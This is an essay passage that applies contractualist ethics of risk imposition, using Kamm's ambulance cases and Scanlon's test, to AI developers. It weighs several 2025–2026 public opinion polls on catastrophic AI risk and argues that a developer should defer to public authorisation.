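We put one another at risk every day without asking. In *Contractualism and risk imposition*, Lenman (2008) suggests that contractualism is well placed to explain why people can reasonably accept exposure to a risk of harm when they couldn't accept someone inflicting that harm directly. But he finds it hard to say what "directly" means, especially if we doubt that an agent's intentions make a moral difference.

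Two ambulance policies devised by the philosopher Frances Kamm illustrate the distinction. Under the first, a city lets its ambulances speed whenever this will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Under the second, the city also forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian if the delay would kill the five patients inside. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second. Asking everyone to live with fast ambulances is different from running down a particular woman whom the driver can see in the road. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such cases have led Lenman and others to combine the ex ante and ex post views.

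The idea of living together also suggests an answer to Jeb. He gains nothing from planes, but he gains from living in a society where people may pursue their own goals even if this puts others at slight risk. His way of life depends on that freedom, and his horse and cart may put a passing motorist at slight risk too.

The developer can't say the same about a one in ten chance of killing everyone. That risk isn't slight, and almost nobody will impose anything like it on the developer in return. The speeding ambulances are a better comparison, since they kill some people while making everyone safer overall. But in Kamm's example, the city has authorised them. Suppose a man decided on his own to race sick people to hospital in his van. Other road users could object even if he saved five lives for every person he killed, because nobody had checked his driving or could tell him to stop.

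### What the public says it would accept

Developers have done little to seek that kind of authorisation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one developer had asked the public what level of risk it would accept. Surveys are a poor substitute for authorisation, but they provide some evidence of what people want.

The most relevant questions come from a survey of 933 Australians, reported by Noetel (2026) in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

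If the catastrophe meant everyone's death, someone with 40 years left who took that second offer would expect to live 59.4 more years instead of 40. Even the cautious person who squares probabilities would take it. So the people who refused were probably thinking about more than the length of their own lives. They may have cared about their children or humanity's future, doubted that they would ever get the benefits, or objected to anyone taking such a gamble with the world.

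*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 US adults, drawn from a panel that recruits people at random. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent would make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

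How many people want to stop depends on the question they are asked. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against unsafe AI, so its results need some caution. Its 2025 poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, found that 64 per cent of American adults said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent said never and 34 per cent said only once it is shown to be safe and controllable. But likely voters preferred required safeguards to a ban in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group.

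It is less clear whom people would trust to decide. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose one of the forms of control on offer, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that people trust nobody. The later polls give some support to the second reading. In Labow's poll, 39 per cent trusted neither main party to handle AI well, and in the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

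None of these surveys asked about the careful developer's choice. Someone who would refuse a 1 per cent risk when the alternative is no AI could still prefer a 10 per cent risk to a 20 per cent one. The results also come from two rich countries with less than 5 per cent of the world's population. Even if a majority favoured building, the minority would not have consented.

The surveys can still inform Scanlon's test, which relies on "commonly available information about what people have reason to want". If half of a population would turn down 20 extra years of life to avoid a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, a developer shouldn't assume that people want whatever maximises their life expectancy. The widespread distrust of company leaders also suggests that the wish for outside control is common, so contractualists can't dismiss it as a peculiar taste.

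Suppose an international body with broad public support told the careful developer not to build, knowing that the rival would go ahead. Premise 4 would let the developer build anyway, because building would halve everyone's risk. But people could reasonably reject a principle that let developers overrule the public whenever they were confident of helping, since it would let the most optimistic developer decide for everyone. The developer should therefore obey, as a surgeon should when a patient turns down a promising operation. But a patient who refuses risks only their own life, whereas the public's refusal would also add 10 percentage points of risk for people who wanted the developer to build, and they would not have agreed to that either.
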